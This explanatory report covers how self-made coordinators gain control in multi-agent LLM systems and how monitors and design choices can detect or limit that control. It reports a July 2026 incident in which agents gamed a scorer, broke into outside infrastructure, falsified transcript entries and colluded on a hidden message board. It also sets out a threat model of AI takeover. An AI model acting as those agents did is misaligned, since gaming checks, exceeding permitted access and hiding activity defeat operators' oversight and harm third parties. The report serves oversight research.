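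*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measures each agent's contribution without rerunning the system with different combinations of agents. A language model works backwards from the final answer and identifies which agents introduced, changed or passed on each point in it. In a team of three agents that answered medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than running every possible combination. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

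However, tracing content is a poor way to find a gatekeeper. A's tick adds nothing to the code that customers use, and D's search function leaves no trace in the final product. Jiang and colleagues themselves found agents that contributed little content but caused a lot of damage when they failed.

Replaying from a late step also saves money. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a method that keeps the conversation fixed up to a decision and then tries other messages from one agent. This would show whether A's last message changed the choice of library, but not whether A's earlier task list did, because that list is part of the fixed conversation.

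### Snapshots and trends

All these figures depend on the period they cover. Short periods look more concentrated by chance. If five agents are equally likely to issue each assignment, the average concentration index for m assignments is

0.2 + 0.8/m

That is 0.22 for 40 assignments and 0.28 for ten. A quiet hour can therefore seem more concentrated than a busy day even if nothing has changed.

Totals since the start of a project have the opposite weakness, which is that they react slowly. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) uses such totals to track how much of a growing network's communication involves each type of agent. Suppose a system's agents send the same total number of messages every day. If agent A sends 20% of them on each of the first ten days and 60% on the eleventh, its share of the total is still only about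 24%.

The index can also stay the same when the leader changes. Suppose that on each of five days a different agent issues 24 of the 40 assignments. The index is 0.40 every day, but 0.20 over all five days, because each agent has issued 40 of the 200 assignments. If A leads every day, both figures are 0.40. Comparing the daily and five-day figures therefore shows whether the role rotates or stays with one agent. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) acknowledges that its runs were too short to tell whether the same agents keep leading.

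Trends are hard to detect in small groups, even with good records. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) follows an economy with 22 seats for agents. The Gini coefficient for rewards fell from 0.582 on October 22 to 0.577 on October 25, but its 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.72, so the fall is not evidence of a trend. The Gini coefficient for the number of items each agent had created was much higher, at 0.745. Taxes and refunds had evened out the rewards but not the activity.

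### Tested on agents, or only borrowed?

Researchers have calculated most of these measures for AI agents, though often in a form that only partly matches the question of control:

| Measure | Original field | Use on AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index and top shares | Economics | Venkatesh and Cui calculated top shares for groups of up to 512 agents |
| Reach | Related to tracing company ownership | Estimated for one agent in the July 2026 incident; Venkatesh and Cui measured cascades |
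| Betweenness | Sociology | *Let There Be Claws* applies it to a social network, and other studies to small groups and channels |
| Approval share | Related to studies of consultation among people | Chen and colleagues counted possible outcomes that need approval, not actual decisions |
| Banzhaf share | Voting theory | Apparently only borrowed, though Lu and colleagues used the related Shapley value |
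| Smallest sufficient sets | Computer security | Chen and colleagues applied them to three coding tools |
| Removal or replacement | Game theory | Lu and colleagues tested both on small teams |

A high concentration, reach or betweenness score may not mean that an agent has control. None of these studies tests whether a high-scoring agent still gets the outcome it prefers when its preferences change. Passaro and colleagues come closest, with stubborn agents in different positions, but their agents were choosing names, not dividing up work.

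The company that owns the booking website could collect the data for all of these measures, because every message and merge goes through its systems. Reid and colleagues point out that this is much harder when agents from many owners meet in an open environment. These agents don't interact through a shared platform, so nobody has the complete log needed to calculate even the shares. Methods that combine partial records from several organisations are still at an early stage.

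## When is a self-made coordinator dangerous, and can a monitor tell?

On the booking website, 45 of 50 changes in a week waited for agent A to approve them, although the company never gave A that job. A's checks may be helping, because the payment page has stopped breaking since they began. Before deciding whether to step in, the company needs to know what could go wrong and whether it would find out in time.

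### How a useful coordinator can do harm

A coordinator can spread its own mistakes. Suppose each of the five agents has a 10% chance of misreading the rule about refunds over $500. If they read it independently and go with the majority, the group is wrong only when at least three agents are, about 0.9% of the time. If the other four adopt A's reading, the group is wrong 10% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but following A removes whatever independence they had.

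In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents tried to get past a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues believe this took up most of the board's activity between the evening of July 9 and the attack on Hugging Face. The agents corrected other mistakes quickly. An agent called OUR057A predicted the next wave of resets from very little evidence, and others soon debunked the prediction after it failed. They could not correct their mistake about the scorer in the same way, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer and it never learned the result. A coordinator's mistake can therefore last longest when its followers get no feedback.

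Unwanted goals can spread in a similar way. One agent recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its assignment, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed because it wrongly believed its chance of passing was close to zero.

A coordinator can also be a single point of failure. If A crashes, B, C, D and E may keep waiting for its tick. If an outsider plants instructions in something A reads, the outsider gains A's influence over the other four. Groups without a coordinator have weaknesses too. A few compromised members can misdirect a swarm, whose members react only to their neighbours. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, points out that a swarm is also hard to stop because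 it has "no head to cut off". An operator that knows about a coordinator at least knows which agent to stop first.

The third danger is that the people in charge come to depend on the coordinator. The company's engineers follow the project through A's list, so if they review A's work, they rely on a record that A wrote. They may also find A hard to replace, because no other agent knows which changes are safe to merge. Wijk and colleagues were in a similar position, because their AI analysts shared a model with some of the agents under investigation. They did not notice the analysts lying, but in a passage that Platformer quotes, they wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it".

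### Could it contribute to a catastrophe?

After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was comparing the incident with earlier ones, not estimating a probability. Six months earlier, in the typical publicly known case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring and hide what they had done.

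Cotra's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After another jump of this kind in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months.
2. The hidden group compromises the systems meant to find it and draws in newer, more capable models.
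3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, including the development of AI, until the group in effect runs the company.
4. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same models, so the group could gain power over them too.

A coordinator could help with the second and third steps, though the argument doesn't require a single leader. A group that outlasts its members' runs needs some way to divide work and pass on what it has learned. PHASEONE10841, for example, gave its notes to PHASEONE[big]. Control in the third step would be de facto, because the company would keep the formal right to decide.

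Some people are less alarmed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. So a message board is not a warning sign in itself, but OpenAI did not know about the one its agents were using from July 8.

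Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". Khlaaf thinks talk of the models' autonomy or intent conveniently lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Some of OpenAI's results suggest the conditions were unusual, since the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But Khlaaf's diagnosis doesn't resolve Cotra's worry, which is partly that AI companies will fail to contain their agents. Better containment also wouldn't have stopped agent A, which never left its environment or broke a rule.

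Another reply is that the agents wanted test scores rather than power. Rao argues that the incident clearly showed agents making their own plans, and to some extent organising themselves, but did not show them inventing a new ultimate goal. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no obvious reason to run a company. Cotra's argument does not require a new ultimate goal, because agents could seek control as a means to almost any goal, and in July many of them wanted access and tools that would be useful whatever the task. The more important gap is that a hidden group inside a company would have to fool people for a long time, and Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI both found that the agents tried to fool the automated scorer but showed little sign of trying to fool people.

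A coordinator can still influence later agents after its run ends if its files remain. The group's activity fell sharply when many runs, including the main coordinators', ended on July 12, which suggested that the group could not keep itself going. But on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the later agents also found the old board and built on the work described there.

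Morris sees this continuity as typical of a tribe, whose norms and institutions outlast its members. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to such human terms in an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called the agents a civilisation and the end of a run a death. The objection is fair where a word implies feelings that nobody has measured. But the reuse on July 19 only required a later agent to find the files, so it doesn't depend on loyalty or tradition.

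These replies weaken Cotra's estimate of how close the incident came to a takeover. They don't show that a coordinator is harmless when its operator doesn't know about it, so the company still needs a way to judge whether A is dangerous.

### Four questions about the role

Each route to harm depends on something the company can check:

- **Do the operators know about the role?** An engineer should be able to name the agent and say what it decides. The engineers at the booking company know that A keeps a list, but not that the others wait for its tick.
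- **Is the role within the task?** The company asked for a working website. Sorting the tasks serves that purpose, but deciding which features customers get is a choice for the company.
- **Can others challenge it?** The best evidence is an objection that changed a decision. If nobody ever objects, the others may agree with everything or may have given up.
- **Can the operators revoke it easily?** They can take A off the project for a day and see whether the others keep merging safely.

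| Role | Known to operators | Within the task | Open to challenge | Easy to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps a task list | Yes | Yes | Yes, others can ignore it | Yes |
| A's tick decides what gets merged | No | Only in part | Hardly, since D gave up without an argument | No, A knows most about which changes are safe |
| PHASEONE[big] assigns research | No | No | Yes, agents could ignore it | Only in part, since other coordinators took over |
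| The appointed lead of Anthropic's 1,000 agents | Yes | Yes | In part, since an automatic grader checked the proofs | Unknown |

The company shouldn't simply count the answers, because one can be enough to make a role harmful. PHASEONE[big] was fairly open to challenge, but its role was harmful because its projects were aimed at cheating. If a role is within the task, the company should worry most when the role is both unknown and hard to revoke, because then nobody can correct a mistake. A role that is only unknown may need no more than a line in the project's documentation.

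The answers can also change while the agent behaves exactly as before. A's list was easy to do without in the first week, but by the fourth week it may be the only full record of the project.

### Turning a measure into an alarm

Nobody can ask these questions about every agent every day, so the company needs an automatic signal to show where to look. The fact that one agent approved 90% of changes means little without a baseline for that kind of task. Suppose that in the company's earlier coding projects, the busiest reviewer approved 20–40% of changes, while in its documentation projects one agent edited nearly everything for style and approved 80–95%. A single threshold of 70% would raise an alarm on every documentation project and miss a coding project in which the share had jumped to 65%.

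Agents can discuss some tasks far more than others. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others, on average. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Anyone monitoring such a group should therefore expect more trouble from long runs on hard tasks.

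A baseline can also make a problem look normal. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other messages since May, so a baseline drawn from all of June's runs would have included message boards. The company should build its baseline only from runs that someone has checked.

Trends can reveal a change that a snapshot misses, provided the monitor counts the right thing. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply. Similarly, A might send 20 messages a day throughout the project while the share of merges that wait for its tick climbs from 10% to 90%.

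Before calling in a human reviewer, the company can look for a second, different kind of signal, such as finished changes piling up whenever A is busy, or agents asking A for permission to do things they are already allowed to do. Either would be more informative than a concentration index for approvals, which rises for the same reason as A's approval share. The reviewer can then ask the four questions and check whether anyone gave A the role.

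### Nine real alarms out of 58

If role seizure is rare, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents seize a role in 1% of runs, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and 5% of the others. In 1,000 runs, it will catch 9 of the 10 seizures and raise about 49 false alarms in the other 990 runs. So only 9 of about 58 alarms, or 15%, will be real.

In general, if p is the share of runs with a seizure, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

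share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Nobody has measured how common seizure is, so the 1% is only an illustration. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumptions, for 1,000 runs | Real alarms | All alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 58 | 15% |
| Seizure in 0.1% of runs | 0.9 | 51 | 2% |
| Seizure in 10% of runs | 90 | 135 | 67% |
| False alarms in 1% of other runs | 9 | 19 | 48% |
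| Two independent signals, both required | 8.1 | 10.6 | 77% |

Better detection would hardly help, because catching all ten seizures would raise the share only to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. In the last row, each signal has the original 90% and 5% rates, and the company misses about one more seizure but gets far fewer false alarms.

That improvement depends on the signals being independent. If busy days tend to trigger both, so that the second signal goes off in half of the first one's false alarms, only about 25% of the remaining alarms are real.

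A second signal also makes it more practical to rerun the work with A's preferences changed. At ten runs for each of two preferences, checking 58 alarms would take 1,160 reruns, more than the number of original runs. Checking the 10 or 11 alarms left after the second signal would take about 210.

A 15% chance of a seizure can still justify a pause. If a pause loses an hour of work and fully prevents the harm, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile as long as a seizure would do more harm than losing about six and a half hours of work. Switching A off for good is a bigger loss than a pause, so the company should want better evidence before doing it.

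In a large system, a monitor must raise alerts rarely enough for people to review them. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. It sent human reviewers about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day. A 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 500,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions alone. The small number of alerts shows that people could keep up with the reviews, but not how many problems the monitor missed.

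### What OpenAI was watching in July

Before the incident, OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring, in which a model reads other agents' reasoning and actions, on its internal coding agents. The ExploitGym agents were a research workload. The warnings about them came from staff, ordinary security tools and eventually Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
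| About May 26 | A team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the research network, and staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the store, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
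| July 16–17 | Hugging Face published news of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to the store | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The detection worked on June 27, and the staff who investigated correctly identified the message board but judged that the run could continue. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance. A more sensitive detector would have done little to fix this, because staff already had the information but it did not reach those who could act on it.

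OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 the run would have continued unless someone had a reason to stop it. With 58 alarms for every 9 real ones, a company that paused on every alarm would pause about six runs for each seizure it caught, so it makes sense to reserve the rule for severe alerts.

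OpenAI also says that its newer monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI had already studied the case when it made this claim. Fortune (2026) questions whether AI monitors are reliable enough, citing Greenblatt's complaint that AI analysis of the incident was "often missing key details, wrong". However, Greenblatt's team was trying to reconstruct five days of activity by 1,200 agents, which is much harder than noticing that one agent plans to break into something.

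### Why reading agents one at a time can miss a coordinator

OpenAI's monitor looks for signs such as deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. An agent that cheats may show these signs in its reasoning, but a coordinator may show none. On the booking website, A reads a change, finds no fault in it and adds a tick. B sees that its change has no tick yet and starts another task, and D does the same after finishing the search function. Each transcript, read alone, shows an agent behaving sensibly. A's control becomes visible only when someone combines the transcripts and sees that 45 of 50 changes waited for A.

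A self-made coordinator is easier to miss in a larger group. Suppose a coordinator sends one assignment to each of 200 agents, and each agent receives 50 messages that day. The assignment is only 2% of each recipient's messages, and it may be a polite request to avoid duplicate work. Sorting all 10,000 messages by sender would reveal that one agent sent 200 assignments. If the recipients pass the work on, the next agents' transcripts may not mention the coordinator, so the monitor also needs the delegation tree.

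Reid and colleagues say one risk of multi-agent systems is that a group can have abilities that nobody approved and that no member has alone. Testing each member separately can't find such an ability, so the company also needs to monitor the group. It can start with simple counts of who assigns work to whom and who waits for whose approval, then have a model or a person read the transcripts the counts flag. Counts and transcripts tend to produce different kinds of false alarm, so together they come closer to two independent signals than two counts would.

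OpenAI planned to include unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that trigger escalation. That could have caught the July message board, whose users were supposed to work separately. It wouldn't catch A, because the booking company wants its agents to coordinate and gave them a board for that purpose.

We can't rely on the other agents to raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched the July transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. D might also post its complaint about the missing tick on the board, which is where A keeps the list.

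All of this requires reliable records. The July transcripts didn't show when actions took place, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and agents could post under each other's names. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the monitors use a different record.

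A company should therefore base its measures on records that the agents can't change, where the software adds the names and times. On the booking website, the company could check the time of each merge in the codebase's history against A's list.

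## Which design choices keep one agent from gaining control?

Good records can show the booking company that 45 of 50 changes waited for agent A, but only after it has happened. The company could instead organise the five agents so that A never gains that much control. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue for this kind of deliberate design because agents that each behave well can still cause harm together when they share limited resources.

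Designers can appoint a coordinator or, more simply, do without one. Someone still has to decide what comes first, so an agent like A may take on that role if it is left open. Appointing an agent gives it authority from the start, which it could then exceed. How hard the choice is depends on how much a group loses without a leader.

### What a leaderless group loses

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 simulated researchers their own agent. The agents ran jobs overnight on a shared budget that was too small for all the jobs. They had to infer how much each job mattered from what the researchers said about deadlines and consequences. A team's score was the value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the best possible result.

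Teams whose agents could message each other scored 30% with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. A single agent that served all the researchers scored 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The researchers then added a lead that had no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it gave advice while every agent kept its tools. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also instructed the lead to rank jobs strictly by value relative to the budget each job used, the teams of four and eight beat the single agent.

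A company can therefore get much of the benefit of a lead agent without giving it sole access to the tools. But this protects the company less than it seems to, because the researchers had told every agent to follow the lead's decisions. If the other agents always follow its advice, the lead has as much control as if it alone had the tools.

A lead can also make a group worse. In another experiment, four users each wanted a software change merged before a deadline, and there were too few test machines to check them all. A single agent serving all four users achieved 79% of the best possible value in the hardest scenario. The teams' results varied widely:

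| Arrangement of the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lead | 65% | 55% |
| A lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| No lead, but a written charter on how to set priorities | 81% | 58% |
| No lead, but the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The same, plus an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| A lead, the order of priority and a first post dropping the last change | 95% | 96% |

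The last three rows rest on only four or five runs per model, so the differences between them may be chance.

### Letting a written rule decide

The release manager's list did most of what a good lead would have done. Once a person has written down which change to give up, no agent gains power by making that decision. The charter's rule was to rank changes by value relative to the testing time they used, but this left the agents to estimate the values, which may be why the charter barely helped Sonnet 5.

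Shared instructions also took the place of a leader in a simulated clinic, where 17 to 52 agents each tried to get an appointment for a patient. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. A single agent without these instructions had a success rate of 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5.

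A written rule works best when people can predict the choices. The release manager had only four changes to rank. On a project that lasts weeks, new tasks appear every day, and an agent that decides where each one goes on the list is setting priorities again.

### Assigning work by order, by lot or by software

Designers can also let agents choose their own work within a fixed procedure. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* tested eight procedures and published detailed results for four. An AI judge scored the answers from 0.25 to 1. These are the results for eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini:

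| Procedure | Quality |
|---|---|
| Agents act in a fixed order, and each picks its own role after reading the finished work before it | 0.724 |
| One agent assigns all the roles | 0.640 |
| Agents announce what they intend to do, then decide | 0.510 |
| Agents all decide at once, using a record of past roles | 0.503 |

The fixed order beat the last procedure by 44%, a very large difference relative to the variation between runs (Cohen's d of 1.86). With 16 agents, it beat the assigning agent by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12% on DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The paper attributes this to finished work being better information than intentions, old records or one agent's plan.

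The fixed order also takes away the power to exclude other agents. In one comparison, 60 agents sat out under each procedure. The assigning agent had excluded all 60 under its procedure, whereas 38 of the 60 under the fixed order had chosen to withdraw.

But the agent that goes first still frames the problem for everyone after it. Choosing a new order at random for each task would put A first only one time in five, on average. The procedure is also slow. If each step takes ten minutes, 16 agents working one after another need 160 minutes, while one agent that assigns tasks to 15 parallel workers needs about 20. Weaker models may also need more structure. In a separate test without the fixed order, letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519.

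Ordinary software can hand out some resources without involving an agent. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes a company whose coding agents used to ask another agent for machine capacity and now get it from a lock, a program that controls access to a shared resource. The company says it is too early to measure the effect.

The merge queue in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment took changes in order of arrival, which is fair in one sense but doesn't rank them by value. Of any two changes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time, no better than chance. With a single agent in charge, it went first 97–100% of the time. Assignment by software therefore works better when a person supplies a list of priorities.

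### Elections and short terms

If a group needs a leader, the designers can limit the leader's term. In AgentElect, the simulation in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, groups of 8 or 20 agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, for up to six cycles. Before every cycle, four candidates propose policies and the other agents vote to elect a leader. The candidates' instructions give them characters that range from altruistic to competitive. A competitive agent wants a large harvest for itself and a small one for everyone else.

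Over 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders kept the resource going 128.6% longer than leaderless groups. They also did better than groups with a permanent leader, with 16.7% more total harvest and 35.5% longer survival. But the average for permanent leaders combines very good and very bad ones, as these results for eight GPT-4o agents show:

| Leadership | Average total harvest |
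|---|---|
| Permanent leader who wants the group to do well | 221 |
| Elected leaders | 179 |
| Permanent leaders of all four characters | 167 |
| No leader | 118 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 |

Elections produce somewhat worse results than a good permanent leader but much better results than a bad one. Harvests were also less equal under elections than under the good permanent leader.

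Elections can fail to protect a group when voters have poor information. In half of the runs, the instructions allowed agents to lie in public. When three of the four candidates were also selfish, GPT-4o groups with elections harvested 122 on average, hardly more than the 118 of leaderless groups under the same instructions. With the same mix of candidates but instructions to be truthful, groups with elections harvested 171. Only the leader saw the true harvest figures at the time, and it wrote the report that the others read. A company that rotates its coordinators should have software publish the equivalent figures.

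AgentElect's simulation doesn't test term limits, because a leader could win every election. Rotation can waste rounds on faulty leaders. If a third of the agents are faulty and the group draws a new leader at random after each failed round, it will need 1.5 rounds on average to find one that isn't faulty. An outgoing coordinator may also keep its influence through what it leaves behind. For example, PHASEONE10841's mistaken belief about the scorer persisted after its handover.

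### Capping a leader's power

How much damage a leader can do depends heavily on what the rules let it take. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120, so the group could safely take $60 a round. Borah compared four versions:

- Four equal agents each choose at the same time and may take up to $30.
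- A "boss" has the same $30 limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took.
- A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left.
- A lying king may also misreport the size of the pool to the others.

Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. Compared with the equal version, the share of runs in which the pool survived fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie.

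The cap gives someone time to step in before a boss can empty the pool, although nobody in Borah's game could remove the boss. If three agents each take a fair $15, $75 is left. A king can take all of it in the first round. A boss can take only $30, which leaves $45, and that doubles to $90. If the others keep taking no more than a fair share, a boss that always takes as much as it can will empty the pool in the fourth round. With GPT-5, the pool survived all five runs with a boss and none with a king.

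Borah's rules gave the leader its position, so the result is about abusing power, not acquiring it. Still, the result is a good reason for a company that appoints a coordinator to set a hard limit on how much of the budget or how many agents the coordinator can use.

### Separating who proposes, who approves and who acts

Dividing a decision between agents also limits each agent's power. If one agent writes a change, another approves it and software merges it, no agent can push a change through alone. The reviewer can still block changes, and so can become a gatekeeper. If only one agent can make proposals, it also has power, because the group can only accept or reject what it offers.

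*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) gives an example in which seven agents vote on a leader's answer. Four accept a mediocre answer, so it wins even though other agents had better ones. The paper's alternative has no leader and is designed to withstand Byzantine agents, which may fail in any way, including by lying or colluding.

1. Several worker agents answer the question separately, without seeing each other's answers.
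2. Several evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts.
3. The evaluators send each other their scores, using a method that stops anyone from telling different agents different things.
4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer in a way that a dishonest minority can't easily distort, and the answer with the highest result wins.

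The last step uses the geometric median. If A₁ to Aₙ are the evaluators' lists of scores for one answer, the geometric median is the list z that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖

where ‖z − A₁‖ is the distance between the two lists. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median, the middle score. Suppose three evaluators are honest and two collude to promote a poor answer:

| Answer | Honest scores | Colluders' scores | Average | Median |
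|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 15, 16, 17 | 0, 0 | 9.6 | 15 |
| Poor | 4, 5, 6 | 20, 20 | 11 | 6 |

The average would pick the poor answer, while the median picks the good one. If a third evaluator joined the colluders, the median would fail too, so the method works only if most evaluators are honest.

Jo and Park tested the method on difficult multiple-choice questions, with up to nine workers on small open models and with stronger evaluators such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Some workers inserted advertisements or changed numbers, and colluding evaluators gave those workers full marks and honest workers zero. Jo and Park report that the method withstood the attacks and improved the quality of the chosen answers.

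Having every worker answer the whole question takes a lot of compute. This design would suit choosing between two database libraries much better than building a website, where the agents have to divide the work. Evaluators that share a model may also share a bias, and taking the median doesn't remove an error that most of them make.

### Approval that someone has actually given

An agent that treats silence as consent relies on others having read its message. Paliskara and colleagues measured how often messages arrive too late in groups of agents arranging a shared meal, a reservation or a trip. In each scenario, one person made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Among the runs that ended in an order, the request was sent to the agent that placed it in 94–99%, but reached that agent's working text in time in only 47–67%.

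The researchers reran the failed runs with different safeguards and counted how often the group now kept the request:

| Safeguard | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and acknowledgements from their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

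Giving one agent the sole right to place the order made no real difference, but making that agent read its messages helped. Written rules against overriding others helped less than the software did, and agents kept overriding requests.

When agent A posts that it will merge a page at two o'clock unless someone objects, the others may be silent only because they haven't read the message. The software would have to wait for their answers, which could delay the merge. If each of the other four agents independently replies within an hour 90% of the time, all four will reply in time only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, but at least two will do so 99.6% of the time. Requiring approval from any two therefore rules out silent consent without letting one slow or stubborn agent hold up everyone else.

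### Can the workers see who directs them?

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents over 365 runs. Some groups had a visible leader that posted summaries under its own name, some had a hidden orchestrator whose edited summaries reached the workers as "Team policy has been updated", and the rest had no leader.

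Fukui's main measure is a "dissociation index", which rises when agents write more privately and use more protective language, and falls when they use more sexual language. In a distressing role-play with lengthy ethical instructions, the index was almost one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader (Hedges' g = 0.975, 95% interval 0.48 to 1.55).

This is weak evidence of harm. The hidden orchestrator's instructions said that the others could not directly see its statements, which gave it an obvious reason to write privately. About half of the difference in private writing came from the orchestrator. The index also counts actions and keywords, so it is a poor guide to what the agents would do. In a separate code review, groups found at least one of three planted errors in all 125 runs, whoever led them. That task was too easy to reveal a difference,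 and the scoring keywords appeared in every review of an error-free document.

In a smaller check, Fukui searched the workers' public and private text for signs that they had noticed the orchestrator, and found only false matches. The company therefore shouldn't expect agents to discover who is steering them. Its software can put the author's name on every summary and policy change with almost no extra work.

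Those names have to be reliable. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created. When agents use each other's accounts, an account name reveals little about which agent is acting. Voting also becomes unreliable, because an agent that controls three of five evaluators' accounts can decide every median. The agents in Jo and Park's system sign their messages with cryptographic keys, but someone still has to make sure that each agent gets only one identity. Inside a company, the operator can issue the keys and prevent agents from creating accounts. When agents have different owners, it may be hard to agree on who should do this.

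The software needs a list of which agents may approve what, as well as signatures. A valid signature doesn't give an agent authority, as the signed messages of July 2026 showed.

### Limiting delegation and replacing a coordinator

If each agent may give work to three others, one agent can reach 3 agents directly, 12 if those agents may pass the work on, and 39 if the next agents may too. Software can enforce a limit on handovers by attaching the original request and a handover count to each task. The limit must also cover newly started agents, or a lead agent could get around it by creating its own workers.

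The drawback of limiting handovers is that an agent with too much to do must return the task instead of splitting it. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, the longest chain of agents depending on each other averaged 1.2 for the easiest tasks and 1.6 for the hardest. A limit of two handovers would probably have hindered those groups little, but larger projects may need more handovers.

People also need to be able to remove a coordinator without stopping the work. In the same paper, groups of 32 agents lost their most connected agent, and the quality of their work recovered within one step. Every agent in those groups was linked to every other, so no messages depended on the missing one. The booking company would find A much harder to replace if A held the only full record. To keep A replaceable, the company should store that record in software and occasionally let the group work without A.

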